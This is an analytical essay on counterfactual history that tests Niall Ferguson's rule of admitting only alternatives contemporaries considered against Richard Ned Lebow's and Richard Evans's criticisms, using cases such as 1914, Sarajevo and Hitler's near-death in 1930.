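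Contemporaries did argue, very briefly, over whether Germany was dangerous. Grey told the cabinet that German policy was that of an aggressor "as bad as Napoleon", and Morley answered that he had given them no evidence. Morley and many other Liberals thought German militarism was a passing phase that Britain should meet with conciliation. On 1 August *The Times* printed a letter from the peace campaigner Norman Angell, who described Germany as "highly civilized" and devoted mainly to trade. So even the hopeful assumption that Germany would grow more peaceful had supporters in 1914. For most of the six steps, a determined reader could find a contemporary who had considered something close, but this would not show whether any of the steps would have happened.

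### The odds of the whole chain

If each of the six steps has an even chance of following from the ones before it, the probability of all six is 0.5^6, or about 1.6 per cent. It rises to about 26 per cent if each step has an 80 per cent chance, and to about 53 per cent if each has a 90 per cent chance. For the whole chain to be as likely as not, the average step would need a probability of about 89 per cent.

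Lebow makes the same calculation for a playful counterfactual of his own, in which Mozart lives to sixty-five, his later music restrains Romanticism and nationalism, and Europe avoids the world wars and the Holocaust. If each of five steps has even odds, the probability of the whole sequence is about 3 per cent. He thinks most interesting counterfactuals are no more probable, because they start with a small change and need many further developments to reach a large one.

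The percentages for 1914 are only illustrations, since nobody can measure the chance that the French would have come to accept German leadership. Some steps also make others more likely. If Berlin had organised Europe for everyone's benefit, French acceptance would have been much likelier, so 50 per cent may be too low for some of the steps. There may also have been other routes to a similar result, perhaps one in which Russia made peace without being defeated. Ferguson wrote that Europe "could" have been transformed, and something with a 2 per cent chance could happen. An observer in 1914 would have thought the actual European Union very unlikely. Lebow himself warns that a low figure for a particular alternative doesn't show that the real course of events was bound to occur.

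But low odds do matter to anyone who uses the counterfactual to judge the decision. In 2014 Ferguson called Britain's entry into the war the "biggest error in modern history", according to *A most surprising peacenik* (Johnston, 2014). To support that verdict, he needs some idea of how likely the better outcome was and how bad the others would have been. By then he seems to have settled for a more modest outcome, since he said only that Britain could have "lived with" a German victory and dealt with Germany's new European empire later. This version assumes that France and Russia lose but not that Germany becomes harmless, so it avoids the weakest parts of the chain. It still assumes that Britain could have dealt with a much stronger Germany afterwards, which Grey and his supporters doubted.

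Under Ferguson's rule, "if Britain had stayed neutral in August 1914" is a plausible antecedent whether the chance of a German-led union was 1.6 per cent or 53 per cent. Readers told that a counterfactual satisfies the rule may easily assume that the whole story has been tested, although the rule tests only the antecedent.

### The larger German army

Lebow accuses Ferguson of breaking his own rule in another counterfactual from *The Pity of War*. In 1913 Erich Ludendorff, then an officer on the German General Staff, had a "maximum plan" to add 300,000 men to the army. Ferguson argues that Germany could have afforded the increase and that a stronger Germany would have been more restrained, and concludes that "a more militaristic Germany might have averted the First World War". Lebow objects that the chancellor never seriously considered the plan, because, in Ferguson's own words, more military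 spending in 1913 was "politically impossible".

This accusation of breaking the rule is weaker than it looks. Ludendorff had written the plan down, with a figure, so at least one contemporary had considered it and left a record. A reviewer of *The Pity of War* in VQR, an American quarterly, reports that German Conservatives, the plan's likely opponents, stubbornly opposed expanding the army for fear of making it more democratic, so they had almost certainly considered expansion too. The plan satisfies the rule if any informed contemporary's thoughts count, but not if only the chancellor's do, unless dismissing an idea as hopeless is a way of considering it. Lebow assumes the narrow reading without arguing for it, although Ferguson wrote "contemporaries".

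Lebow has a better example from the same book. Ferguson suggests that Ludendorff should have pulled his forces back, asked for an armistice and offered to give up Belgium when his spring offensive stalled in April 1918. As Lebow says, Ludendorff does not seem to have considered this, and in this case he was one of the people who would have had to act on it.

The admission that the spending was politically impossible is a stronger objection to the counterfactual of a larger army, because it holds no matter whose thoughts count. Schools History's *Niall Ferguson on finance and the causes of the war* contains extracts from a 1994 article in which Ferguson explains the obstacle. The Prussian Conservative party and the defenders of the federal states' rights together kept down the central government's revenue, and with it the size of the peacetime army. In December 1912 the Kaiser declared that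 the German people were ready to make any sacrifice for military purposes, but Ferguson says that "he was wrong". The Kaiser had considered heavier military spending and believed that the country would pay for it, and Ferguson overrules him because of what he knows about German taxes and parties. Ferguson is probably right to do so, but he is then judging what was possible by his own knowledge of the constraints rather than by the record of what people considered.

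One can defend the counterfactual without claiming that it could have happened. In the 1994 article, Ferguson uses it mainly to identify a cause. He argues that Germany had the economic means to arm more heavily but domestic politics prevented it, so domestic politics were one of the roots of the war. An impossible antecedent can help identify a cause, just as Fogel could measure the contribution of railways without believing that Americans might have done without them. But Ferguson's 1997 rule has no exception for counterfactuals of this kind.

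The 1994 article gives some grounds for believing that a stronger Germany would have been more peaceful, although Lebow says that Ferguson offers none. It quotes Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the General Staff, who said in May 1914 that "to wait any longer meant a diminishing of our chances", and who expected Russia to complete its armaments within two or three years. Moltke might have been less eager for war if Germany had been keeping up with Russia.

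Lebow's other objections are stronger. France and Russia would probably have responded, and if each had added only half as many men as Germany, their combined increase would have matched Germany's and left the General Staff no better off. A bigger army might also have made German leaders more confident of winning and readier to fight. Germany would still have wanted to support Austria-Hungary, and that wish helped to push it into taking the risk. Moltke's fears make Ferguson's conclusion possible, but Lebow's points leave little reason to think it likely.

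### How far the other chapters kept to the rule

John Reilly writes in *The Long View* that, after laying down their sober principles, Ferguson and his collaborators "proceed to have a party with them". His review describes what each chapter of *Virtual History* changes, so each can be compared with the rule.

| Author | What changes | Did contemporaries consider it? |
|---|---|---|
| John Adamson | Charles I attacks the Scottish rebels in 1639 instead of negotiating | Yes, Charles had taken an army north |
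| J. C. D. Clark | The Stuart kings last longer and share power among several parliaments, so the American colonies stay | Doubtful, since the federal scheme is largely Clark's own suggestion |
| Alvin Jackson | Parliament enacts Irish Home Rule in 1912 | Yes, it had a bill before it |
| Andrew Roberts and Ferguson | Germany prepares early enough to invade Britain in May 1940 | Only for a landing later that year |
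| Michael Burleigh | Nazi Germany defeats the Soviet Union | Yes, Hitler planned for it |
| Jonathan Haslam | The Soviet Union and the West avoid the Cold War | In part, since Churchill and Stalin both wanted a deal on spheres of influence |
| Diane Kunz | President Kennedy lives | People expected it but had little reason to discuss it |
| Mark Almond | Somebody other than Gorbachev leads the Soviet Union | Probably, since the party had other possible leaders |

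Most of the antecedents pass a generous version of the rule, which may explain why Gelman found the authors fairly rigorous. But several chapters satisfy the rule while relying on knowledge that nobody had at the time. Adamson's case for a royal victory in 1639 depends on the Scots having been much weaker than the English knew. Charles considered the option himself, but Adamson estimates his chances with knowledge the king lacked. Burleigh, by contrast, relies on Hitler's own plans for the conquered territories. These are evidence of what Hitler intended, but Reilly doubts that the Nazis could have made their economic and demographic schemes work.

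Kunz's chapter is a useful warning that records of what a leader considered can mislead. Kennedy was considering the withdrawal of some American advisers when he died, and a historian could cite this as proof that he would have pulled out of Vietnam had he lived. Reilly explains that Kennedy was acting on reports that South Vietnam could win by 1965 with the help it was already getting. A few months later, the people who wrote those reports were predicting disaster. Kennedy considered withdrawal because he had been badly informed, so the fact that he considered it is little guide to what he would have done once he was better informed.

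Alvin Jackson kept most closely to the rule, and Reilly finds his chapter among the more painfully constrained. At best, Jackson concludes, Ireland might have avoided a rebellion, but a civil war was likely anyway. Such a modest conclusion could count in the rule's favour, but it may come more from Jackson's caution about consequences, which the rule does not require, than from his choice of a bill that Parliament had actually debated.

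Lebow thinks Adamson and Clark sensibly ignored the rule, but this is easier to accept of Clark than of Adamson, because the king in Adamson's counterfactual at least faced the choice. Lebow considered Ferguson's own chapter on 1914 one of the less convincing, although few counterfactuals in the book have antecedents that contemporaries discussed more thoroughly.

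## What Lebow said the rule leaves out, 2000 to 2010

Ferguson and Lebow both wanted historians to take counterfactuals seriously, but Lebow thought that Ferguson's rule would put them in a "straitjacket". In his 2000 review, Lebow described how the rule would limit historians. They could ask about elites who kept written records, but hardly anyone else. They could ask about deliberate decisions, and about governments whose members felt safe enough to write down their thoughts or confide in a colleague, a journalist or a relative. They could not ask what would have happened without a sudden impulse, an oversight, an accident, a storm or a coincidence. Lebow added that P. Nash had offered a similarly restrictive definition in 1991, six years before *Virtual History*.

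Ferguson's rule excludes people who left no archives because it requires a record that contemporaries considered an option. A defender of Ferguson could include these people by dropping that requirement. The rule would still exclude most accidents, because people rarely consider a particular accident before it happens.

### People who left no records

The record requirement favours the people who ran things. A historian might ask how a peasant revolt would have gone if the villagers of one valley had stayed at home. Tax rolls, court judgments and a landlord's letters may survive, but the villagers probably wrote nothing about whether to join. Unless the landlord recorded their doubts, the strict rule forbids the question, though it would allow the same question about a duke who kept a diary. Levy later made the same objection in a passage quoted by Elman and colleagues, which mentions "non-elite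 groups for which there are no written records".

Ferguson gives a partial answer in the 2017 forum, where he cites Collingwood, a philosopher and archaeologist of Roman Britain who thought historians could recover a thought from anything that expressed it, including an object somebody had made or used. This allows counterfactuals about some people who could not write. But a wall shows only what its builders decided to do, while a counterfactual depends on the plans they rejected, which usually left no physical trace.

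Lebow argues that good counterfactuals differ little from ordinary history, which also often relies on inference. Donald Kagan's acclaimed study of the Peloponnesian War attributes an elaborate plan to Pericles. Kagan says Pericles expected an alliance with Corcyra to deter Sparta from helping Corinth. If deterrence failed, the Athenians would stay behind their walls and let the Spartans ravage the countryside until they tired of it and the peace party regained power in Sparta. Lebow calls this account purely speculative. He also admires Mark Elvin's study of China, which argues that empires expand until the burdens of size cancel their technological lead, and that the taxes needed for defence then ruin the peasants who pay them. But Elvin never shows that any Chinese leader adopted the policies he describes for the reasons he gives.

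If historians accept such reconstructions of what did happen, it seems odd to require a document before they can discuss what did not. The one good reason to be stricter with counterfactuals is that nobody can check a plan against a war that never took place, whereas Kagan can at least compare the plan he attributes to Pericles with what Athens went on to do. But this is a reason to want good evidence of every kind, not just what contemporaries wrote about their options.

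Fear also distorts the archive, because a minister who disagreed with Stalin had every reason to keep the disagreement out of the files. A historian who relied only on the files would conclude that such governments had few alternatives, especially the most frightening ones. To find out how much Gorbachev mattered to the end of the Cold War, Lebow would study the other men who might have succeeded Konstantin Chernenko in 1985, such as Grishin, Romanov and Ligachev. He would infer their policies from their past commitments and the situation they would have inherited. This takes a lot of evidence, but the men need not have written down what they would do in power.

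Conspirators destroy evidence for similar reasons. Dragutin Dimitrijević, the head of Serbian military intelligence and a key figure in the plot against Archduke Franz Ferdinand, regularly burned his papers. Historians of 1914 would like to know which options he weighed and rejected, but under the record requirement those options count no more than ones nobody thought of.

### Impulse, oversight and chance

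Even a complete archive would contain no record of contemporaries considering an option they had all overlooked. If a general forgot to guard a bridge, nobody at headquarters considered guarding it, which is why a historian might want to know what a guard would have changed. Ferguson's rule excludes that question almost by definition. It is less clear whether the rule excludes questions about impulsive acts. A king who strikes an envoy in a rage has not considered the alternatives, but his courtiers may have expected him to keep his temper, and one of them may have said so in a letter.

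Lebow goes too far when he says that the rule excludes all acts of nature. Ferguson remarked in the 2017 forum that the weather doomed the Spanish Armada and favored D-Day. General Eisenhower delayed the D-Day landings by a day because of the forecast, so he had plainly considered what a storm would do to them, and the case satisfies Ferguson's rule. Lebow himself mentions the typhoon that destroyed a Mongol fleet on its way to Japan. The Mongols may never have thought about a typhoon, but they had certainly thought about reaching Japan, which is what the counterfactual describes.

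So if the rule covers expected outcomes as well as decisions, it lets historians remove an accident much more easily than add one, because people were usually planning for a world without the accident, and few people plan for an accident that narrowly fails to happen. This difference is arbitrary, as it was with the monkey that bit King Alexander.

Lebow's last category is the meeting of independent chains of events. In a summary of his later book, *Forbidden Fruit* (2010), Lebow gives the social revolution of the 1960s as an example. He traces it to a new youth culture, the birth control pill, the civil rights movement and the Vietnam War, which had separate causes but together had effects that none would have had alone. People at the time discussed each of these at length, but it would be much harder to find someone in 1959 who had considered the combination. Ferguson does not say whether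 a historian may combine thoughts that different people had about different things. Lebow thinks that the First World War and the end of the Cold War also came from such combinations, and that neither was close to inevitable.

### The archduke's car

Lebow's main example is the assassination at Sarajevo on 28 June 1914. While the archduke and his wife, Sophie, were on their way to the city hall, one of Gavrilo Princip's accomplices threw a bomb at them and missed. The visit went on, but the cars at the head of the procession later made a wrong turn and had to back up, so the archduke's car stopped. In Lebow's account, Princip had just come out of a bar, lamenting the plot's failure, and found the car in front of him. He stepped forward and fired two shots at point-blank range.

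Almost any small change would have saved the archduke. His escort could have called off the procession after the bomb, or the leading cars could have kept to the route. The Washington Times (2014), reviewing a later book by Lebow about a world in which the archduke survives, adds that Princip's pistol could have jammed or his arm could have been unsteady. None of these changes depends on the others.

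If Ferguson's rule covers only decisions, it excludes the jammed pistol and the unsteady arm, since nobody chose between a pistol that worked and one that didn't. It also seems to exclude the correct turn, because the driver made a mistake and never weighed one street against the other. A defender could reply that somebody had planned the route, so contemporaries had considered the option of the cars staying on it. This is fair, although planning a route is different from considering what would happen if a driver left it.

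A historian who changes only people's decisions can still find other ways for the archduke to survive. The archduke had received several warnings before the trip and could have cancelled it. His advisers wanted him to leave Sarajevo straight after the ceremony at the city hall. The conspirators in Belgrade sent Princip an order to abandon the plot, which he could have obeyed. Contemporaries considered all these options, so Sarajevo is weaker evidence against the rule than Lebow's list suggests.

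But some of the changes the rule permits make worse counterfactuals than the ones it forbids. If the archduke had publicly cancelled his visit, determined assassins might have tried to reach him at the army manoeuvres outside the city, and the historian would have to follow a new plot instead of removing one death. Leaving early, as his advisers suggested, is a small enough change, but it was luck that they suggested it. If they had said nothing, the car could just as easily have taken the correct turn, and the archduke would have been just as likely to survive. It is hard to see why the plausibility of his survival should depend on whether they spoke.

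If the rule covers outcomes that contemporaries expected, it permits a counterfactual in which the archduke survives Sarajevo, because the officials who arranged his visit expected him to go home alive. But it is then no longer a rule about options, and it allows historians to remove almost any event that surprised contemporaries.

### Whether his survival would have mattered

Lebow's second test for every counterfactual is that the antecedent must have a real chance of leading to the consequent, since many near misses in history would have made no difference. The archduke's survival would have removed the pretext for attacking Serbia, and it might also have kept an opponent of war alive. The historian Richard Evans (2014), reviewing Lebow's *Archduke Franz Ferdinand Lives! A World Without World War I*, recalls a lunch with the archduke's grandson, who believed there would have been no world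 war because his grandfather firmly opposed the war party in Vienna. The grandson was hardly impartial, but if he was right, even this small antecedent changes two things at once, and historians cannot easily tell how much of the effect would be due to the missing pretext and how much to the living archduke.

An essay on Oxford University Press's blog (2022) argues that the great powers "changed everything", beginning with Austria-Hungary's ultimatum to Serbia on 23 July, by which time the assassination was slipping from people's memories. This fits Ferguson's rule, since ministers chose to send the ultimatum and could have chosen otherwise. But a decision can matter enormously and still depend on an event to prompt it. Lebow has argued that delaying the assassination by as little as three years might have prevented the war, because conditions in Europe were changing fast and at least one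 of Austria-Hungary, Germany and Russia might no longer have been willing to risk it. Other scholars disagree. Goertz and Levy's *Causal explanations, necessary conditions, and case studies* (2005) includes both Lebow's chapter on contingency and one by Paul Schroeder on the First World War as "an unavoidable war".

This quarrel is about the consequent, which Ferguson's rule does not test. Even Schroeder could accept that Princip might easily have missed.

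### Three more near misses

Lebow says Ferguson's rule would also exclude counterfactuals about three other events. In 1572 the Duke of Alba, who was fighting the Dutch rebels for Spain, fell ill and handed command of his army to his son. In the summer of 1930 Hitler was nearly killed in a car accident. In March 1981 John Hinckley shot President Reagan, who recovered.

| Change | Ferguson's rule, covering decisions only | Ferguson's rule, covering expected outcomes too | Minimal rewrite |
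|---|---|---|---|
| Alba stays well in 1572 | Excluded, since nobody chose his illness | Allowed, if people had expected him to keep his command | Allowed |
| Hitler dies in the accident of 1930 | Excluded | Excluded, unless somebody had foreseen it | Allowed, since he nearly did |
| Reagan dies of his wounds in 1981 | Allowed only if the gunman's plans count | Allowed, since the gunman intended it | Allowed, since the bullet needed to move only a few millimetres |

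Hitler's accident in 1930 is the strongest counterexample to Ferguson's rule, because the rule excludes his death on both readings. Ferguson asks for possibilities that people contemplated "before the fact", so it would not be enough that witnesses may well have said afterwards that he was lucky to be alive. Yet Hitler came so close to dying that it would be strange to call his death implausible, and few changes to the twentieth century could have mattered more.

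Reagan's case shows that Ferguson's rule and minimal rewrite can favour very different antecedents. A historian who wants to know what Reagan contributed to the end of the Cold War has to remove him from office. Lebow prefers to change the path of Hinckley's bullet, because depriving Reagan of his victory in the 1980 election would take a complicated scenario with many steps. Ferguson's rule favours defeat in 1980, even though it would have required a much larger change, because millions of Americans carefully considered the alternative to Reagan and voted for it.

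On the Alba case, Lebow writes, "For want of aspirin, a continent may have been lost." He follows the historian Geoffrey Parker. Alba's inexperienced and arrogant son took over the siege of Haarlem, refused the town's offer to surrender on terms and so prolonged the revolt. Philip II of Spain came to believe that the Dutch held out only because England was helping them, and decided to deal with England directly. The defeat of the Armada in 1588 then opened North America to settlers from northern Europe and made the United States possible.

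A historian who followed Ferguson's rule could ask instead what would have happened if the son had accepted the town's offer. He turned it down, so the alternative was certainly one that contemporaries considered. But changing his answer means changing his character or judgement, whereas sparing his father a fever changes nobody's character. Lebow's antecedent is therefore better, though his consequent is much weaker, because it depends on a chain of events from an illness in 1572 to the founding of a country two centuries later.

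Lebow's later definition counts against it. In *Forbidden Fruit*, Lebow (2010) describes minimal rewrites as small, credible changes that are "close in time to the outcome they wish to alter". In 2000 he had treated closeness in time as one of several things that make a counterfactual more plausible. The Sarajevo and Reagan cases, which the book keeps, fit the tighter wording well, but the American half of the Alba story does not.

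Minimal rewrite also lets in too much, since millions of people narrowly avoid an accident every day. Ferguson disliked deriving momentous results from trivial changes, and he mocked Pascal for suggesting that Roman history would have been different if Cleopatra had had an uglier nose. Lebow replies that small changes often have big effects, but that this one is arbitrary because nothing in the situation would have made her nose different. A good counterfactual arises from its context and has a mechanism to bring it about, as the wrong turn at Sarajevo does. This requirement removes most of the silly cases, whatever anybody thought at the time. It doesn't identify which near misses would have mattered, and Lebow admits that this is the real difficulty.

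### Counterfactuals that could not have happened

The changes described so far could all have happened, and Lebow calls them "plausible-world" counterfactuals. He distinguishes them from "miracle" counterfactuals, which change something that could not realistically have been otherwise. He takes the term "miracle" from the political scientist James Fearon. One example, from Tetlock and Belkin, is that if the Bosnians had been blue-nosed dolphins, NATO would not have allowed their slaughter. The example is a way to ask whether NATO was slow to act because many of the victims were Muslims, and whether it would have moved sooner for victims who aroused more sympathy in the West.

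Miracle counterfactuals can also test a theory. Most people who study the Cold War think nuclear weapons prevented a war between the superpowers. The political scientist John Mueller imagined the same period without them and argued that both sides would have kept the peace anyway, because they were broadly satisfied with what they had and remembered the losses of the Second World War. No small change could have prevented the invention of nuclear weapons, since that would require rewriting a century of science and politics. The exercise is still useful, because anyone who thinks the weapons kept the peace is already making a claim about what would have happened without them.

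A counterfactual with an impossible antecedent still requires careful reasoning about what would follow. Lebow complains that Mueller removes nuclear weapons but leaves the rest of the Cold War unchanged, including the Cuban missile crisis, although Khrushchev would have had little reason to send missiles without nuclear warheads.

Lebow cites Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes as a precedent for the method. Euclid supposed that somebody had a complete, finite list of primes. If you multiply them all together and add one, dividing the result by any prime on the list leaves a remainder of one, so the list must have left out a prime. The comparison is loose, because Euclid's supposition contradicts itself and is therefore false, while a world without nuclear weapons involves no contradiction and proves nothing by itself. Lebow's more ordinary example, from economics, is closer.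 Economists raise prices far beyond anything they expect to see in a real market to learn what consumers prefer.

Lebow says Ferguson's rule would exclude all miracle counterfactuals. People who pose such counterfactuals do not claim they are plausible, so failing a plausibility test is no objection to them. But the record requirement would rule out both Mueller's question and Fogel's calculation about the railways.

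### Lebow's eight criteria

Lebow did not want to leave historians without rules. He proposed eight criteria for plausible-world counterfactuals, taking or adapting four from Tetlock and Belkin and one from a later paper by Tetlock:

1. State the antecedent, the consequent and the reasoning clearly, along with any conditions that the antecedent needs.
2. Make sure that the antecedent does not undermine that reasoning.
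3. Make sure that any further changes needed to produce the antecedent do not undermine it either.
4. Change as little of the past as possible.
5. Name the theories, findings and assumptions behind the argument.
6. Remember that each added step makes the whole chain less probable.
7. Work out what else the antecedent would have changed.
8. Ask whether later events would have brought history back to its original course.

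Several of these concern the consequent. Lebow illustrates the eighth with a Spanish victory in 1588, an example of how even a spectacular change can fade within a generation. Colin Martin and Geoffrey Parker think that a Spanish army, once ashore, would almost certainly have conquered England. They think the English would soon have thrown the Spaniards out, though, because Philip II's successor was a much less capable ruler with an overextended empire.

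Like Ferguson's rule, the first, third and fourth criteria limit which antecedents a historian may use. In Lebow's version of minimal rewrite, the nature of the changes matters more than their number, so several small, realistic changes may be better than a single unrealistic one. Following Weber, he reasons that the more a historian changes people's values, goals and circumstances, the harder it becomes to predict what they would have done.

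None of the eight mentions where the idea for a counterfactual came from. Lebow defends this omission in reply to scholars who want antecedents to follow from an established theory. He says the most credible antecedents are assassinations, illnesses, undelivered messages and last-minute changes of travel plans, which no theory of politics predicts. HIV researchers give their models arbitrary values for the virulence of the virus or the success of a treatment, and nobody objects, because the aim is to see what follows. Lebow concludes that a counterfactual should be judged by how researchers use it, not by its origin. This argument also applies to Ferguson's rule, which admits or rejects an alternative according to who thought of it, though Lebow is not discussing Ferguson at this point.

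### Quarantine and the Black Death

Lebow still gives great weight to what contemporaries knew. Some historians have argued that timely public health measures could have greatly reduced deaths from the Black Death, the plague that reached Europe in the fourteenth century. Lebow responds that Europeans would first have had to recognise that human action could affect the spread of the disease. Their rulers would also have needed the authority and the will to impose drastic limits on travel and trade, probably against the wishes of merchants and the rich. He finds both conditions unrealistic for the period and points out that large-scale quarantines against plague came only in the eighteenth century. The antecedent, that Europeans took timely public health measures, fails because it depends on these other implausible changes.

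Ferguson would probably reject large-scale quarantine too, but he would look for a record of someone considering it, while Lebow looks for the knowledge and power to carry it out. If one physician in 1348 had written a letter urging every king in Europe to close his borders, the letter would satisfy Ferguson's rule, at least if any contemporary's thoughts count. It would make almost no difference to Lebow, because the kings would still have lacked the means and probably the will.

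The two approaches also differ in the opposite case. A small port with a strong government could control its own harbour far more easily than a king could control a continent. Ragusa, now Dubrovnik, ordered travellers from infected places to spend thirty days in isolation in 1377, a generation after the first outbreak. A historian might ask whether a similar port could have done the same in 1348. Under Lebow's criteria, the historian would investigate what the port's officials believed about contagion and what powers they had over shipping. If nobody there had proposed isolation, this would be evidence that they did not yet understand the disease well enough, but other documents could outweigh it, whereas under Ferguson's rule the lack of a proposal would settle the question.

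Lebow's treatment is better because he explains why the thoughts of contemporaries matter. People can't choose a policy that depends on knowledge they lack, so the absence of an idea from the record often shows that a decision could not have been made. But an illness or a jammed pistol can occur without anyone having thought of it, so the absence of the idea doesn't show that the event was impossible.

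### How much is left to the historian's judgement

Ferguson could fairly answer that the test now depends mostly on what counts as "realistic". Lebow says that plausible-world counterfactuals must not violate readers' understanding of what was possible, but modern readers disagree about this and know how things turned out. Two historians who disagree about whether a fourteenth-century port had enough authority over its merchants cannot settle it by going to the archive, as they could if they disagreed about whether a minister's letter exists. Lebow concedes that his criteria can only help to weed out poor counterfactuals, not validate one.

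His own research gives further grounds for worry. In their work on the Cuban missile crisis, he and Tetlock also asked experts when a peaceful end had become inevitable, and when all the more violent endings had become impossible. Logically these are the same moment, but the experts saw more contingency when they answered the second question. In a survey of international relations specialists, those most attached to theories were the most dismissive of plausible-world counterfactuals and the most likely to argue that later events would have put history back on course. Lebow's eighth criterion encourages this argument, which a scholar can use to protect a favourite theory as easily as to test one.

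*Forbidden Fruit* discusses these problems at greater length. Lebow describes further experiments of this kind, in which he found the estimates of policymakers and scholars easy to manipulate. The book also adds methods for attacking a counterfactual after building it, to find out how robust the real outcome was. This is a sensible precaution that gives some check on historians who are too fond of their own alternatives. But the historian who built the counterfactual usually also decides when the attack has succeeded, and Ferguson wanted a rule because he did not think such decisions should rest on the historian's imagination alone.

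## Evans's criticism of 2013 and the charge of determinism

Unlike Lebow, who wanted better rules for counterfactuals, Richard Evans, a Cambridge historian of modern Germany, doubted that historians had much need of them. In *Veränderte Vergangenheiten* (2014), the German edition of his book *Altered Pasts* (2013), Evans recalls that his interest began in 1998, when he and Ferguson took part in a television discussion. He lectured on the subject in Belfast in 2002 and turned the lecture into an essay, "Telling It Like It Wasn't", which the American journal *Historically Speaking* reprinted in 2004 alongside several responses. In *Altered Pasts*, which grew out of later lectures in Jerusalem, he concludes that counterfactuals are "marginal" to the study of the past.

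Evans criticizes *Virtual History* at length, but his main objections are not about Ferguson's rule. Ferguson, Nolan and the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein all replied to Evans's book, and none of them reports him objecting to limiting counterfactuals to options that contemporaries considered. Evans's definition of a counterfactual, which Nolan quotes, doesn't include this limit either. It requires only that "one alteration in the timeline" should lead to a different outcome.

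### What Evans objects to

Rosenfeld's *Whither 'What If' History?* (2014) sums up Evans's case as plausibility, politicization and popularity. Evans comes closest to Ferguson's rule when he discusses *If I Had Been*, the 1979 collection that Ferguson also criticised. Its editor, Daniel Snowman, told contributors to have each leader choose a slightly different but entirely plausible course of action. In one essay, Benjamin Franklin calms the discontent in the colonies and prevents the American Revolution. According to Sunstein's *What If Counterfactuals Never Existed?* (2014), Evans welcomed Snowman's constraints but complained that such essays put "enormous imaginary power into the hands of individual politicians".

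This objection also applies to counterfactuals that satisfy Ferguson's rule. A leader may consider an option but lack the power to carry it out, like the Kaiser, who believed in 1912 that Germans would pay for a larger army. *Past as Prologue*, the Washington Examiner's review of *Altered Pasts*, describes the imaginary power as an ability to see and comprehend more than most mortals can. The rule does prevent one abuse, because a historian who follows it can't give Franklin an idea that nobody had until the twentieth century. But the historian can still exaggerate how many colonists would have listened to Franklin.

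Evans also thinks that counterfactual history serves conservative politics. Times Higher Education's *Altered Pasts* quotes him as saying that the Right wants to "reenthrone the individual actor" in history, and he complains that the genre is nearly all politics, war and diplomacy. Ferguson's rule encourages this emphasis, whatever the politics of those who use it, because elites leave most of the records, as Lebow had pointed out. The historian Francis Gavin, whose views Elman and colleagues summarise, worries that counterfactuals draw researchers towards individuals and towards accidents, which are easy to imagine happening differently. Ferguson's rule guards against too many accidents but worsens the bias towards individuals.

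### The charge of arbitrariness

To call Ferguson's rule arbitrary is to say that contemporaries' recorded thoughts are too weakly linked to what could have happened to mark its limits. Whether something could have happened depends on the state of the world just beforehand, including where people were, what they wanted, how strong they were and the weather, while largely different factors determine whether anyone considered it and whether a record of their thoughts survived.

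The epigraph of Evans's book helps to explain this charge, though the charge isn't his. In it, the Dutch historian Johan Huizinga writes that historians must keep returning to a moment when the known factors still seemed to allow different outcomes. A historian writing about Salamis must treat a Persian victory as still possible. Bloch and Trevor-Roper asked for much the same thing, but Huizinga refers to the factors rather than to what the Greeks and Persians thought about them. The Persians had a large fleet at Salamis, so they could have won even if no Greek had ever worried about it.

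The charge of determinism is weaker for deliberate decisions, since a cabinet won't choose neutrality if none of its members thinks of it. It is strongest when a historian applies the rule to illnesses, storms and bullets.

An arbitrary limit can also allow implausible counterfactuals. Evans believes that Germany's Weimar democracy was essentially doomed by the early 1930s, though he does not think the Nazis were bound to replace it, since the army might have set up a dictatorship with Nazi support. Many Germans in 1932 hoped that the republic would survive and said so in print. If Ferguson's rule made an outcome plausible just because contemporaries had considered it, the republic's survival would be plausible however strong the forces against it. Evans may be wrong about the strength of those forces, but a historian who wants to know whether the republic could have survived has to study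 them. Evans advises historians to work out how chance and contingency operate in a context that limits their impact.

### Choice without chance

Ferguson presented *Virtual History* as an antidote to determinism, so it is a problem for him if counterfactual history is itself deterministic, as some critics say. The publisher of Evans's *Altered Pasts* quotes a *Guardian* reviewer who says that Evans finds "an even greater determinism" in it. The wording is the reviewer's, not Evans's, and could mean several things. Some of these concern Ferguson's rule, and others concern only the way people write counterfactuals.

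One possible meaning of the charge is that the rule allows for choice but not chance. As *Notes on Ernest Nagel's Philosophy of History* points out, Ferguson objects to Hegelian and Marxist determinism because it seems to deny the role of both individuals and chance. If his rule covers only decisions, it restores the role of individuals but not of chance. Ferguson describes his method as "replacing the enigma of 'chance' with the calculation of probabilities", and says it spares historians the choice between a single determined past and an unmanageable infinity of possible ones.

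Strictly speaking, the rule is not determinist. It allows that Charles I could have attacked the Scots in 1639, and one open choice is enough to make determinism false. The complaint is a sound objection to the rule if it is restated as the claim that the rule makes the past look less open than it was. A historian who may change only decisions has to leave every illness and misfired gun as it was.

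This objection would be odd coming from Evans, because he thinks that counterfactual historians rely too much on chance. He complains that they often start from failed assassinations, the untimely deaths of kings and sudden reversals in battle. He grants that such events had major effects but says that "larger factors had to come into play" before anything serious could follow. Yet he opens his own first chapter by asking what would have happened if Hitler had died in the car accident of 1930, a change that Ferguson's rule excludes.

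### The conflict with chaos theory

Ferguson's introduction to *Virtual History* is subtitled "Towards a 'chaotic' theory of the past". He uses "chaos" to mean "stochastic behaviour in deterministic systems", in which each event causes the next but nobody can predict the outcome.

A little arithmetic shows how this is possible. The rule x → 4x(1 − x) multiplies a number between 0 and 1 by one minus itself, then by four, and is applied again to each result. Nothing here is random, but if you start from 0.3 and then from 0.300001, the gap between the two sequences roughly doubles at each step on average. Since 2^20 is about a million, the two sequences no longer resemble each other after some twenty steps. Anyone who had measured the starting point to only five decimal places could not have predicted the result.

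A chaotic system is unpredictable but still determined. If the starting number is exactly 0.3, the twentieth result could not have been different. Chaos theory therefore helps Ferguson answer people who claim to know where history is heading, but not those who hold that, given everything that came before, events could not have gone otherwise.

It also conflicts with his rule. In his 2017 reply to Evans, Ferguson cites the butterfly whose wings in Brazil set off a tornado in Texas. He compares it to small decisions, which the rule can accommodate, but he then says that the weather matters greatly in history and that much else in the human past is probably chaotic too. In that case, many important causes will be things that nobody noticed, let alone considered, and Ferguson's rule prevents historians from asking about them.

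The problem shows in a case Ferguson mentions in the same reply, Georg Elser's attempt to kill Hitler with a bomb in a Munich beer hall on 8 November 1939. Hitler had left a few minutes before the explosion because fog was forecast and he had to return to Berlin by train instead of flying. The rule allows a historian to ask what would have followed from Hitler's death that night, at least if Elser's intentions count. But the weather saved Hitler, and a historian who looked only at what people had considered might never learn how close Elser came to succeeding.

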